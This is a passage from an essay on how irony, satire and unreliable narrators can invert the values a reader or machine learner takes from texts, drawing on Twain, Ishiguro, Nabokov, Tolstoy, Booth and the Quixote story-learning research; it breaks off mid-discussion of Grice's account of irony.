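# Irony, satire and unreliable narrators in learning human values from texts

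## How a text can state values its author rejects

Writers can use irony, satire and unreliable narration to state values they reject. Anyone learning human values from books has to distinguish these statements from sincere ones, and a mistake can reverse a book's meaning. A well-known example is chapter 31 of Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, the boy who narrates the novel, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. A swindler who shares their raft betrays Jim for forty dollars, and a local farmer now holds Jim for the reward.

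Huck takes this as a sign that Providence has caught him stealing the property of a woman who never did him any harm, and he believes that people who do such things go to everlasting fire. He kneels to pray, but the words will not come. So he writes to Jim's owner to tell her where Jim is, and at once he feels "all washed clean of sin". Then he remembers how Jim stood Huck's watch as well as his own on the journey so that Huck could sleep, and how Jim called him the best friend he ever had. He picks up the letter again, says "All right, then, I'll GO to hell", and tears it up. He decides to take up wickedness again, beginning by stealing Jim out of slavery.

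Literal value extraction means collecting the evaluative statements in a text and recording each one as the author's own opinion. A reader or computer program that did this with this chapter would record that helping a slave escape is wicked, that reporting him to his owner is right, and that a person who helps him deserves hell. Each entry matches Huck's words, but the novel conveys the reverse, that the letter would have been a betrayal and that tearing it up is among the best things Huck does. Value inversion means recording a value as a book's message when the book was written to reject it, or recording a value as rejected when the book was written to support it.

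Twain explained what he meant directly in an introduction he drafted in 1895 for a reading from the novel. The Mark Twain Project's *Mark Twain's Revisions for Public Reading, 1895–1896* prints it from his notebook. The passage he was introducing comes from chapter 16, where Huck faces much the same choice and saves Jim with a lie about smallpox. Twain's moral was that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". He added that a conscience "can be trained to approve any wild thing you want it to approve". The moral fits chapter 31 at least as well.

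In the same notebook entry, Twain recalled that in slaveholding days the whole community, including paupers, agreed that slave property was sacred, and that this had seemed natural enough to him then. Huck's statements therefore record fairly accurately the morality of the town where he grew up, and a historian could use them as evidence of it. The literal extractor's mistake is to attribute that morality to the book instead of to the people the book describes.

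Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) uses Huck, Heinrich Himmler and the theologian Jonathan Edwards to examine how sympathy relates to "bad morality", by which Bennett means a morality whose principles he deeply disapproves of. He says that he cannot prove his own morality better and simply expects his readers to agree with him about the cases. Twain depends on a similar agreement. Nothing in chapter 31 declares that slavery is wrong, and a reader who thought it right could follow every sentence and take Huck at his word. Interpretation therefore depends partly on the reader's prior belief, meaning what the reader already thinks about the subject or the speaker.

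### Whose view a sentence expresses

The author is the person who wrote the text, in this case Samuel Clemens, who published as Mark Twain. Most readers have only the book to go on, so critics also speak of the implied author, meaning the author a reader infers from the whole text, including the values the work seems to support. The narrator is the voice that tells the story, and may differ from the author in knowledge, honesty and values. Huck is fairly honest with the reader about what happens, and differs from Twain mainly in the values he professes. This makes him an unreliable narrator as the critic Wayne Booth used the term, for narrators whose words or conduct depart from the implied author's norms.

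Irony is saying something while signalling a different, often opposed, attitude to it. Huck is sincere when he calls himself wicked in chapter 31 of *Huckleberry Finn*, so the irony is Twain's. Satire is writing or performance that ridicules a target, often by imitating or exaggerating the target's voice. The chapter is also partly satirical, since Huck's scruples reproduce the Sunday-school piety of a slaveholding town.

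A voiced view is one that a text states, whoever is supposed to hold it. An endorsed view is one that the text as a whole supports. *Huckleberry Finn* voices the view that helping Jim is a sin but endorses the view that Huck is right to help him, although no sentence in chapter 31 states that he is right.

Readers can miss irony, as the literal extractor does with Huck, or imagine irony in a sincere statement. Twain's notebook remark about hearts and consciences seems sincere, because the entry goes on to describe in earnest the terrors of a hunted slave and the community that would have betrayed him. But a suspicious reader could mistake it for one of the mock morals from Twain's lecture tour. The Mark Twain Project explains that the tour had a facetious plan to morally regenerate the human race through lessons from his own stories. The tale of the jumping frog, for instance, illustrated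 the folly of putting too much faith in a passing stranger.

Missing irony and imagining it where there is none can both invert the values a reader takes from a text. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely, because a reader who takes nothing at face value will miss less irony but imagine more of it.

### Why anyone would extract values from stories

The main argument for learning values from stories is that nobody can write those values down in full. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that encoding a comprehensive set of values in a computer by hand is intractable for anything as complex as the real world. There is no user manual for humanity to scan into a machine, but there is the collected fiction of human cultures. People need no training to tell stories, and stories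 often report what characters are thinking, which an observer of real behaviour cannot see. Riedl's colleague Brent Harrison gave a more practical reason in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*. Teaching values by demonstration or criticism would take a great deal of human effort, he said, while stories are plentiful.

*Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (Riedl and Harrison, 2016) proposes a system called Quixote. It uses stories to determine the rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a software agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most.

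*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes the full process. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, write short accounts of how some activity goes. Software groups sentences of similar meaning into events, discards any sentence that fits no group, and works out which orders of events are allowed. The result is a plot graph, made up of events, precedence relations and mutual exclusions. A precedence relation x → y means that x must happen before y, though not necessarily immediately before. A mutual exclusion means that two events never occur in the same story.

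One plot graph can generate many acceptable stories. The system arranges these in a tree, where each path from the root to a leaf is one complete story. It matches the events to actions the agent can take in its simulated world by comparing their wording. The agent tracks its place in the tree and earns a reward whenever an action advances the story.

In its press release on *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Georgia Tech explained that Quixote learns to expect a reward whenever it acts like the protagonist rather than randomly or like the antagonist. The actual procedure is cruder, because it rewards the next event in a graph of story events and has no step for identifying the protagonist or determining whether the storyteller approves.

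The usual illustration is an errand to a pharmacy, which Harrison and Riedl simulated in *Towards Learning From Stories* (2016). The agent has to bring home a strong drug, which requires money and a prescription, or failing that a weak drug, which requires only money. An agent rewarded only for obtaining the strong drug would tend to steal it, because theft takes the fewest actions. For this test, the researchers drew the plot graph by hand instead of crowdsourcing it. The graph generates 213 stories, none of which includes theft.

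Each new event in the tree earned the agent a base reward of 10, which the researchers scaled by the share of stories containing that event. Every other state reduced its reward by 1. After 200,000 rounds of practice, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drug and went home. Each examination had a one-in-four chance of not producing a prescription. If the agent got no prescription at the clinic, it tried the doctor's office, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drug. It never stole. The agent succeeded on the terms of the experiment, but it had learned only that theft does not advance a story about buying medicine, not that theft is wrong in general.

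The limitation is easier to see in the crowdsourced test, where Harrison and Riedl chose a bank robbery as the activity. When the only reward was for the robber leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the cash and left without dealing with anyone, which happens in none of the collected stories. The stories were meant to make him rob the bank the way people expect a robbery to go. This is a sensible aim for designers of video-game characters, whom Harrison and Riedl had in mind. It also means that Quixote will learn good conduct from its stories only if the storytellers have described good conduct.

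### Simple stories and a missing item on a list

Irony did not arise in any of this work, because the author, narrator and character of each story agreed, so the view voiced was also the view endorsed. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl called the stories "somewhat literal" and gave examples: John walks to the bank, John withdraws the money, John stands in line. He said that when people tell a computer stories of this kind, they tend to describe what should happen. He told WABE that his team asked for something closer to explanations because artificial intelligence could not yet truly understand novels and films.

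A follow-up study, *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), used real published stories but still avoided the problem. It took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each sentence could be labelled correctly by which character it described. After training on half the sentences, the best classifier labelled about 91% of the other half correctly.

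The team also tested its classifiers on story events from an old handbook of plots and from summaries of science-fiction shows. It first removed the handbook's overtly racist or misogynistic events and dropped sentences on which its human labellers disagreed too much. These precautions were reasonable in an early experiment, but they probably also removed some of the material most like Huck's chapter.

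In his position paper Riedl did look ahead to harder texts. He listed four challenges for a machine that learns from stories:

- Writers leave out what they assume every reader knows.
- Understanding a story takes common sense.
- Stories are full of metaphor and of metonymy, which is calling a thing by the name of something associated with it, as in "the crown" for a monarch.
- Making up new stories takes creativity.

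Irony is not on the list. Riedl did say that computers would probably need human-level comprehension of narrative to find the values in a text, and this would presumably include a grasp of irony. The omission still matters, because a machine that takes a metaphor literally will often produce something absurd, which may alert somebody, while one that takes irony literally will produce a clear and usable but wrong value.

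The paper also proposes treating what characters do as demonstrations of socially appropriate behaviour. This works rather well with Huck. A program that copied his conduct and ignored his opinions would learn to tear up the letter and go to Jim's rescue, though it would also learn to lie a good deal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* pointed out at the time that heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking the rules, and Huck's actions would at least give the program an example of this.

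Don Quixote is the opposite case. Riedl told Science Friday that he named the system after Cervantes's hero because the character learns a set of values from a set of stories. That description is accurate but incomplete. Cervantes wrote the novel, published in two parts in 1605 and 1615, to mock a man who takes chivalric romances as a guide to life. Don Quixote charges at windmills because he believes they are giants, and his attempts at rescue often leave people worse off. A learner rewarded for acting like him would copy the behaviour that the book ridicules. WABE nonetheless told its audience that the system teaches robots to behave like Don Quixote and to interact with humans ethically.

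### From chosen stories to everything in print

Riedl eventually wanted to move from purpose-written stories to the whole output of a culture. He opposed curation because, he argued, a curator claims to know better than society what is right. He said of a culture's stories that "it should all go in", as quoted in Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It to Read*. In answer to worries about bad examples, he told Science Friday that antiheroes are a small minority in fiction as a whole and that a learning system will pick up the most common values. The Vice reporter had mentioned unreliable narrators as well as antiheroes, but the quoted reply covers only antiheroes. Riedl's argument works fairly well for the occasional admired criminal but less well for irony, because a reader who takes the ironic passages on a subject literally may misread them all in the same direction.

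AI developers have since come close to including everything, though by a different method. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, which include fiction and satire as well as news, manuals and argument. This training has no plot graph and no separate step for extracting values from a story, so designers have no obvious point at which to check whose view a sentence expresses. The training text includes Huck's verdict on himself, along with many of the essays and study guides that explain why he is wrong.

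## What literary theory says about unreliable narrators

For more than sixty years, critics have argued about how a reader can tell that a narrator's values differ from a book's. Wayne Booth, an American critic of the Chicago School, began the argument in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). He called a narrator reliable if the narrator's words and conduct agree with the norms of the work, by which he meant the implied author's norms, and unreliable if they don't.

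Because the definition concerns norms, a narrator can report every fact correctly and still be unreliable. Dan Shen's handbook entry *Unreliability* gives an example from Ambrose Bierce's story "Oil of Dog" (1911). The narrator recalls how as a boy he helped his "honest" mother throw babies into a river, which he believes nature had thoughtfully provided for the purpose. He reports the events accurately, but he is wrong to call his mother honest and to think the river was meant for this. A program that checked his story only for factual errors would miss both misjudgments.

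Some critics define "unreliable" more narrowly. Shen notes that Seymour Chatman confined the term to errors about story events, while Dorrit Cohn kept it for factual errors and called a narrator with the wrong values "discordant". Álvarez-Amorós (2021), in *Revisiting ‘Third-Person’ Narrative Unreliability*, reads Booth as covering both factual and ideological discrepancies. Lists of famous unreliable narrators therefore tend to mix liars with narrators like Huck Finn, who reports events accurately but misjudges them morally. At first sight, only narrators like Huck are a problem for someone learning human values from texts.

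### Six types of unreliability

James Phelan and Mary Patricia Martin proposed a finer classification in a 1999 essay on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day* (1989). Ansgar Nünning, in *A Companion to Narrative Theory* (2005), calls it the most systematic and useful classification to date. In their scheme, narrators report events, interpret (or "read") them, and evaluate (or "regard") them. A narrator can do each of these three jobs wrongly or insufficiently, which gives six types of unreliability.

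Ishiguro's narrator, Stevens, supplies examples of all six. He is an ageing English butler who spends a few days in 1956 driving to the West Country to see Miss Kenton, the former housekeeper at Darlington Hall. On the way he recalls his years serving Lord Darlington, who worked for friendship with Germany between the wars and ended up helping the Nazis.

| Type | What the narrator does | An example from Stevens | Can it cause value inversion? |
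|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Gets an event wrong | He remembers standing outside Miss Kenton's door, convinced that she was crying, but first assigns the memory to the wrong occasion | Only indirectly, if the false fact changes who seems to be in the wrong |
| Underreporting | Leaves out an event that matters | He never mentions his own tears on the night his father dies | Only indirectly, for the same reason |
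| Misreading | Misunderstands what is going on | He takes a letter from Miss Kenton as a sign that she wants her old post back | Indirectly, if a judgement rests on the misunderstanding |
| Underreading | Understands too little of what is going on | He records her attempts to get a response from him without seeing that she cares for him | Indirectly, for the same reason |
| Misregarding | Judges by values that the work rejects | He looks back on the night of his father's death with a sense of triumph, because he went on serving the guests | Yes, directly |
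| Underregarding | Judges soundly but does not go far enough | He dislikes dismissing two Jewish maids, but treats his dislike as irrelevant to his duty | Sometimes, though it more often makes a value look weaker than it is |

Misregarding is the only type of unreliability that inverts a value by itself, because the narrator states the very judgment that the work rejects. A narrator who lies about facts can still convey the right value. A thief who swears that he never took the money speaks as if theft were wrong, so literal value extraction would record the right value from his false statement. False facts do harm when they change who seems to have wronged whom, as when a murderer describes an attack as self-defence. A reader who believes him may conclude that the book approves of the killing.

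One type of unreliability can also cause another. Shen points out that misreporting can result from mistaken values, and Stevens's omissions seem to have the same cause. He leaves out his tears because he thinks a good butler would not have cried.

### Why reversing Stevens's values does not work

Stevens believes that a great butler has dignity, by which he means the ability never to step out of his professional role while anyone is watching. He also believes that such a butler attaches himself to an employer of high moral standing and then trusts that employer's judgement. When Stevens's father, who also works at the house, dies upstairs during an international conference in 1923, Stevens stays below with the guests. Lord Darlington asks whether he is all right, because he looks as though he is crying, and Stevens blames the strains of a hard day.

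In the 1930s Lord Darlington orders Stevens to dismiss two maids because they are Jewish. Stevens tells the reader that his every instinct opposed it, but he tells Miss Kenton only that they must do their duty and that his lordship understands such matters better than they do. She says she will resign in protest, but she has nowhere to go and stays. Lord Darlington later regrets the order. When Stevens then tells Miss Kenton that the dismissals distressed him too, she asks why he always has to pretend.

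A program that took Stevens literally would learn that a good servant puts his employer's wishes before his own judgement and feelings. A cleverer program might notice that Stevens is unreliable and reverse his verdicts. That would work well enough on Huck, but here it would teach the program that dignity and loyalty are worthless, which is also wrong. Near the end, on the pier at Weymouth, Stevens tells a stranger that Lord Darlington at least made his own mistakes, while he himself only trusted. He asks, "what dignity is there in that?" He still cares about dignity, but he now suspects that he looked for it in the wrong place.

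Ishiguro offers another idea of dignity through Harry Smith, a villager who argues that it belongs to every free person with opinions of his own, not just to gentlemen. Smith is something of a bore and his neighbours do not take him very seriously, so he hardly speaks for Ishiguro. The endorsed view is probably close to the idea that self-command and loyalty are real virtues but do not excuse a man for handing over his conscience or neglecting the people he loves. No sentence in the novel states this view, and a record that only allowed "approves" or "rejects" could not capture it.

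A single label for the whole narrator would also be inadequate. Shen observes that a narrator's reliability can vary from one stage of the narration to another. By the time he reaches Weymouth, Stevens judges his life much better than he did when he set out. It is hard to say how much better, since he ends by resolving to practise his banter to please his new American employer.

Several kinds of signal help readers recognize an unreliable narrator. Shen lists those that the critic Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan identified: the facts contradict the narrator's views, the outcome contradicts an earlier report, other characters consistently disagree with the narrator, or the narrator's own language contradicts itself. Lord Darlington's remark about the tears is such a signal, because Stevens reports it without admitting what it means. Kathleen Wall, who also wrote about this novel, pointed to a narrator's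 verbal tics. Shen accepts that these help with some texts but not necessarily with others.

### Distance, sympathy and blame

Readers do not always think less of a narrator when they discover that he is unreliable. Phelan (2007), in *Estranging Unreliability, Bonding Unreliability, and the Ethics of Lolita*, distinguished estranging unreliability, which increases the distance between the narrator and the audience the author writes for, from bonding unreliability, which reduces it. Earlier critics had mostly studied the estranging kind, so Phelan concentrated on the bonding kind and, as Shen reports, divided it into six subtypes. One is "sincere but misguided self-deprecation", which describes Huck's verdict on himself very well. Another is partial progress towards the norm, which would fit Stevens on the pier. The other four cover narrators who are literally wrong but metaphorically right,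 narrators whose naivety makes familiar things look strange, narrators whom the reader compares playfully with the implied author, and narrators whom the reader compares optimistically with someone worse.

Phelan's article is about Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* (1955), a hard case because the two effects conflict. Its narrator, Humbert Humbert, is a middle-aged scholar who marries a widow to get near her twelve-year-old daughter, Dolores Haze. After the mother dies, he takes the girl across America and abuses her. Humbert is learned and very funny, and he often accuses himself before the reader can, which makes him good company. He also describes what he does as love and claims that the child seduced him. Yet he contradicts this account when he mentions that she sobbed every night as soon as he pretended to be asleep.

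A reader can enjoy Humbert's prose and still see Dolores as a captive child, and Nabokov's design seems to require both. But readers who let that enjoyment bring them closer to Humbert morally will take over his values along with his jokes. His description of Dolores survives in the common noun "lolita", which means a precociously seductive girl. A learner that gave more weight to eloquent or likeable narrators could make the same mistake. But one that discarded everything a discredited narrator says would lose Humbert's report of Dolores's sobbing, which is the best evidence in the book against him.

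In a 2003 article, Greta Olson asked why narrators go wrong, and distinguished fallible narrators from untrustworthy ones. As Shen explains it, circumstances mislead a fallible narrator, whereas an untrustworthy one goes wrong because of his own disposition. Readers tend to excuse the first and grow sceptical of the second. Nünning's summary of Olson instead links fallible narrators with errors of fact and untrustworthy ones with errors of judgement. Huck Finn would be untrustworthy in Nünning's version, because his errors are moral, but fallible in Shen's, because his upbringing is to blame for them. Shen's version suits him better, since few readers regard him as untrustworthy.

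Critics have disagreed about Stevens on similar grounds. Daniel Schwarz called him imperceptive rather than unreliable, because he is not untruthful. Shen answers that however honest narrators are, their narration is unreliable if it fails to report, interpret or evaluate correctly or sufficiently. This is a problem for anyone extracting values from texts, because signs of lying will not expose a fallible narrator, who believes everything he says. Honest people with bad values also state those values most plainly.

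### Design or reader?

All these distinctions depend on a standard that the narrator fails to meet. For Booth and Phelan, that standard lies in the design of the work. In their view, an author arranges a text so that attentive readers will recognize that the narrator is unreliable, and a reader who doesn't has misread it. Shen calls this the rhetorical approach and reports that most theorists who write about unreliability follow it.

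In the 1990s, the German literary scholar Ansgar Nünning attacked this account, arguing in *Reconceptualizing the Theory and Generic Scope of Unreliable Narration* that readers project unreliability onto a text. A reader who finds something inconsistent or bizarre can make sense of it by deciding that the narrator is deluded or wicked. What seems bizarre depends partly on the reader's everyday knowledge, including ideas about normal psychology, ordinary morality and the customs of the author's period. It also depends on literary knowledge, such as the conventions of a genre or stock characters like the trickster. A narrator who would seem mad in a realistic novel may be reliable in science fiction.

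Nünning drew his evidence from the critics themselves. William Riggan, who wrote a book on unreliable first-person narrators, claimed that an implied author was always discernible behind them. But when he explained how to recognise an unreliable narrator, he appealed to "normal moral standards" and "basic common sense and human decency". Nünning concluded that Riggan was measuring narrators against his own values. A pederast, Nünning wrote, would find nothing wrong with *Lolita*. Because people differ about what is decent, critics may disagree about which narrators are reliable.

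The example only weakly supports Nünning's point, which depends on a reader who shares Humbert's values finding him reliable. But Humbert also breaks rules he professes, and the text records the girl's misery whatever the reader thinks of it. Nünning repeats the remark in a 2005 chapter but concedes that even pederasts may have moral codes that Humbert violates. By then Nünning had moved towards the position of Phelan, who objected that reading an inconsistency as a signal makes little sense unless somebody designed it as one.

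Nünning demonstrates the combined approach on Ian McEwan's story "Dead As They Come" (1978), in which a rich man falls in love with a shop-window mannequin. He buys her, names her Helen, and comes to believe that she is betraying him with his chauffeur. Readers need their own knowledge of the world to see that Helen is a dummy and cannot be unfaithful, but McEwan also provides clues in the text. The narrator reports that the shop assistants avoided his eye and smiled and glanced at each other when he asked to buy her, and he does not understand why. He praises conversation in which both sides can develop their thoughts freely, then explains that he talked while Helen listened. Any competent reader can find these contradictions, even one who does not share the usual beliefs about mannequins.

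### The Kreutzer Sonata

Tamar Yacobi, of the Tel Aviv school of narrative theory, treats unreliability as only one of several hypotheses that can explain inconsistencies in a text. In her chapter in the *Companion*, she tests this view on Leo Tolstoy's *The Kreutzer Sonata* (1891). A nobleman called Pozdnyshev tells a fellow train passenger how he murdered his wife out of jealousy and was acquitted. He has since decided that sexual intercourse is the source of all social evils and that people should give it up, even within marriage and even if this ends the human race.

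Readers have disagreed ever since over whether Tolstoy meant it. Yacobi distinguishes five mechanisms by which they deal with the story's oddities:

- The *existential* mechanism explains an oddity by the nature of the fictional world. If marriages in Pozdnyshev's Russia really are as bad as his, then his sweeping statements about marriage are fair.
- The *functional* mechanism explains it by the purpose of the work. Tolstoy said he had given artistry only just enough room for the terrible truth to show, so roughness may be deliberate.
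- The *generic* mechanism appeals to the conventions of a genre. The novelist J. M. Coetzee reads the story as a secular confession, whose speaker claims to tell an essential truth about himself.
- The *perspectival* mechanism blames the narrator. On this reading, Pozdnyshev's contradictions expose a jealous and disordered mind, and Tolstoy stands at a distance from him.
- The *genetic* mechanism blames the author. Pozdnyshev's wife has six children in one chapter and five elsewhere, which looks like a simple slip. Some readers explain the whole doctrine in much the same way, as Tolstoy's own confusion or fanaticism.

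Yacobi thinks Pozdnyshev most likely speaks for Tolstoy, even though a murderer who preaches an absurd doctrine might seem an obvious case for the perspectival explanation. The story opens with two sayings of Christ on sexual morality, one of which recommends celibacy. In the debate before Pozdnyshev begins, his opponents discredit themselves. One of them, a merchant who preaches strict morals and has taken part in an orgy, was a decent man in the earlier drafts. The fellow passenger at first raises the objections a reader would raise and ends in tears. Tolstoy later published an afterword under his own name, and its first five points condense Pozdnyshev's argument.

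If Yacobi is right, a reader who assumes that no serious author would share a wife-murderer's opinions imagines irony that isn't there and inverts the story's values. This is the opposite of the mistake a literal reader makes with Huck. Decency doesn't prevent this mistake and may even encourage it, because the more repellent a reader finds Pozdnyshev's doctrine, the more tempting it is to decide that Tolstoy was mocking it.

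Yacobi expects the controversy to continue. Shen objects that if all five mechanisms are equally valid ways of organising a text, then blaming the author's carelessness is as good as recognising a deliberate signal. Shen also notices that when Yacobi and Nünning analyse stories, they tend to look for what the author intended, as the rhetorical critics do. Shen's objection is a fair criticism of the theory in its strongest form, but not of Yacobi's practice. The case for Tolstoy's sincerity rests on evidence that the rival hypotheses explain less fully.

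### The quarrel over the implied author

Booth's definition depends on the implied author, a concept many theorists have wanted to abandon. Kindt and Müller's *The "Implied Author". Explication and Use of a Controversial Concept* explains why Booth needed it. In the 1950s the New Critics, then an influential school in American universities, taught that appealing to an author's intentions was a fallacy. Booth accepted this but still wanted to discuss the moral values that authors build into their books. Placing an implied author inside the text let him discuss intended values without seeming to discuss a real person's intentions. Kindt and Müller call this a compromise that made his theory less clear.

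The French theorist Gérard Genette left the implied author out of *Narrative Discourse* (1972), which supplied much of the vocabulary for describing narratives. In a 1983 sequel, he argued that narratology, the study of how narratives work, had no need to go beyond the narrative situation. Wolf Schmid's handbook entry *Implied Author* (2013) finds his position ambivalent. Genette allowed that readers form an idea of the author from "everything the text lets us know", but he refused to treat that idea as an extra agent who takes part in telling the story.

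Kindt and Müller's own objection is that the term "implied author" blurs the line between description and interpretation. A critic who says that Stevens narrates in the first person and does not mention his tears is describing the novel, but one who says that the novel condemns his obedience is interpreting it, and should explain what meaning is and how to establish it. By attributing the judgement to "the implied author", a critic can present an interpretation as if it were a plain feature of the text. Kindt and Müller therefore propose dropping the term from description. For interpretation, they propose that critics who want to establish what the writer meant should say "the author". Other critics should say "textual intention" or "narrative strategy", and state what lexicon they use to determine the meaning of the text's elements and what assumptions lead them from description to meaning.

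Nünning adds that the concept is incoherent, since the implied author is supposed to be both the whole text and somebody who communicates through it. The phrase "*the* implied author" also suggests that only one interpretation is correct. Schmid takes a more practical complaint from later work by Kindt and Müller, that neither Booth nor his followers have shown how to identify the implied author of a given text. Booth's later book on irony does offer a procedure for some cases.

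Schmid accepts the criticisms of the implied author but does not think they justify abandoning the concept, partly because the substitutes are no better. "Text intention", for example, is problematic because texts do not have intentions. He also cites Rimmon-Kenan's argument that without an implied author it is hard to analyse a work's norms when they differ from the narrator's. Phelan answered the charge of incoherence by moving the implied author out of the text. He redefined it as a streamlined version of the real author, made up of the beliefs and abilities that go into writing a particular book.

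Booth begins his own defence, in his chapter in the *Companion*, with his students, who identified closely with Holden Caulfield, the teenage narrator of J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. They identified with him so closely that they missed the clues to his faults and took most of his words as Salinger's own. Booth wanted a term that would help them separate the narrator from the author they inferred from the book, and that inferred author from the real person who wrote it. The novelist Saul Bellow once told him that revising a novel meant wiping out the parts of himself that he didn't like. Readers of Robert Frost's "A Time to Talk", a poem about a farmer who stops hoeing to chat with a friend, infer a generous and companionable author, though some biographies describe Frost as a cruel husband and father.

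This seems to be the strongest practical reason for keeping the concept of the implied author. An extractor that replaced the values of Frost's poem with those of his household would learn worse values and misreport the poem. In a related case, Schmid says that Tolstoy was much less convinced of many of his ideas than the implied authors of his late works were. If so, *The Kreutzer Sonata* may firmly endorse a doctrine that Tolstoy only half believed. Kindt and Müller could reply that "the author, as far as this book shows" means the same thing in plainer words, and for most purposes it does.

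### One set of values or several

If the rhetorical critics are right, a novel has values built into its design, and an extractor succeeds only if it recovers them. Value inversion is then an error even if every living reader makes it. The values in a novel's design can conflict, however. Schmid finds a split implied author in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, where one Dostoevsky defends God's justice and another undermines the defence. An accurate record of that novel's values would have to include both.

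Kindt and Müller's first proposal, to say "the author", also gives an extractor a single target. It allows outside evidence such as Tolstoy's afterword or Twain's notebook, although many writers left none. Under their second proposal, the values recovered depend on the extractor's stated interpretive assumptions, so two programs with different assumptions could recover different values without either being in error.

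On Nünning's earlier view, an entry such as "this novel condemns obedience" is incomplete until it specifies the readers for whom this is true. There would be one set of values for each community that shares a moral outlook, and value inversion could only mean departing from some community's reading. If readers recognise a bad narrator by their own moral standards, a machine without standards will recognise none, and one with bad standards will find the worst narrators reliable. Books could then refine a machine's values if they were already decent, but could not give it decent values from nothing.

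The problem is less circular than Nünning's early argument implies. Dolores's sobs, the shop assistants' smiles and Lord Darlington's question about the tears all count against a narrator, and a learner can use them if it knows what sobbing and smiling usually mean, which requires much less than a complete morality. But such clues do not settle every case. For *The Kreutzer Sonata*, it is probably sensible to follow Yacobi in keeping the competing explanations and weighing the evidence for each. Even the right explanation would tell a learner only which values the story supports, not whether to adopt them. Tolstoy seems to have agreed with Pozdnyshev that the human race should let itself die out, and hardly anyone would want a machine to learn that from him.

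## How readers work out what an ironic text means

Wayne Booth, who defined the unreliable narrator in 1961, described in *A Rhetoric of Irony* (1974) how a reader gets from ironic words to the view behind them. The book deals mostly with stable irony, which has a definite meaning that readers can recover. The University of Waterloo's chapter summary, *Wayne C. Booth. A Rhetoric of Irony, (1974)*, gives four marks of stable irony. First, the author intends it. Second, the author leaves it unstated, so the reader has to reconstruct the meaning. Third, once the reader has done so, the reader is not invited to undermine that meaning in turn. Fourth, the irony concerns a limited matter and not life in general.

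Booth divided the reconstruction into four steps. They are easy to follow in Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), a pamphlet whose speaker recommends that the Irish poor sell their one-year-old children to the rich as food.

1. The reader rejects the literal meaning because it clashes with something he knows. In this case he knows that people do not publish such schemes in earnest.
2. He tries out other explanations. Perhaps the speaker is mad, or an enemy of the Irish wrote the pamphlet as a hoax.
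3. He decides what the author knows or believes. Swift was dean of St Patrick's Cathedral in Dublin and had already defended Irish trade in print, so he presumably did not want anyone to eat Irish children.
4. He chooses a new meaning that fits this decision, for instance that landlords already treat the Irish poor like cattle.

The third step matters most. A reader who knows that the literal meaning is wrong still has to choose another, and his choice depends on what sort of person he takes the author to be. If he knows nothing about Swift, he has to infer Swift's beliefs from the same pamphlet he is trying to interpret.

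Booth thought that readers who miss irony go further wrong than readers who miss metaphor or allegory. A naive reader who takes an allegory as a plain story still has something like the experience its author planned, but one who overlooks irony "will totally misunderstand what is going on".

### Five kinds of clue

A reader can only take the first step if something prompts him to. Booth sorted the prompts into five kinds:

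- *Straightforward warnings in the author's own voice.* These include titles, epigraphs and outright statements, such as Nabokov's denial that he is his narrator.
- *Known error proclaimed.* The speaker garbles a popular saying or a historical fact so badly that the author can hardly have done it by accident.
- *Conflicts of facts within the work.* The speaker says one thing and later contradicts it. Typically a plausible but false voice speaks first, contradictions creep in, and then a correct voice puts the matter right.
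- *Clashes of style.* The language does not suit the subject or the supposed speaker.
- *Conflicts of belief.* The speaker expresses beliefs that the reader doubts the author holds.

None of these clues proves that a text is ironic. Booth warned that even a direct statement by the author may be ironic, and that a contradiction may only mean the author was careless. He also described how he had read irony into a story whose author intended none. He thought that finding irony makes readers feel clever, which tempts them to keep looking for it after they have found all there is.

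The fifth kind of clue is probably the most important for anyone learning values, but it is the least dependable, because a reader who shares the speaker's beliefs sees no conflict between them and what a sensible author would think. Booth therefore expected all readers to struggle most with irony that mocks their own beliefs. He listed prejudice among five "crippling handicaps" in judging irony, along with ignorance, inattention, lack of practice and emotional inadequacy.

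Some irony has no definite meaning to recover. In unstable irony, the reader can tell that the author is undermining something but cannot settle on what the author means instead. In the extreme case, the author suggests that the universe is absurd and that every statement can be undermined, including that one. Booth's main example was Samuel Beckett. It might be right to record such a work as endorsing no values, although Booth pointed out that readers who call Beckett's work empty still respond to it with strong feeling.

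The critic William Empson, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, agreed with Booth that people use the word "irony" much too loosely. But he also described an ironist who takes a balanced view and tries to stay friends with both sides. In that case, Empson wrote, the literal meaning supports whichever belief is more official. A reader who threw out the literal meaning would lose half of what the ironist thought.

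### Three accounts of one ironic sentence

Philosophers and linguists have mostly studied irony in single spoken sentences, where it is easier to see what the speaker is doing. *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023) gives a good test case, in which Diana has recommended a new vegetarian restaurant to Nausicaa and Richard. After a very disappointing main course, Nausicaa says to Richard, "The food is really succulent!"

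Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, explained such remarks by the rules that people normally follow in conversation, one of which is to be truthful. Nausicaa breaks this rule so openly that Richard cannot believe she is trying to deceive him. He therefore looks for something else she might mean and settles on the opposite, that the food is bad.

This account gets Nausicaa's opinion of the food right, but it makes her remark rather pointless, because either Richard already knows what she thinks or she could have told him plainly. It also doesn't work for everything she might say ironically. She could ask, "Did you remember to get their business card?", which is just as ironic, but a question has no opposite. Grice later added that irony has to express a hostile or derogatory judgement, or a feeling such as indignation or contempt. That seems correct, but a rule for finding opposites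 does not explain where the contempt comes from.

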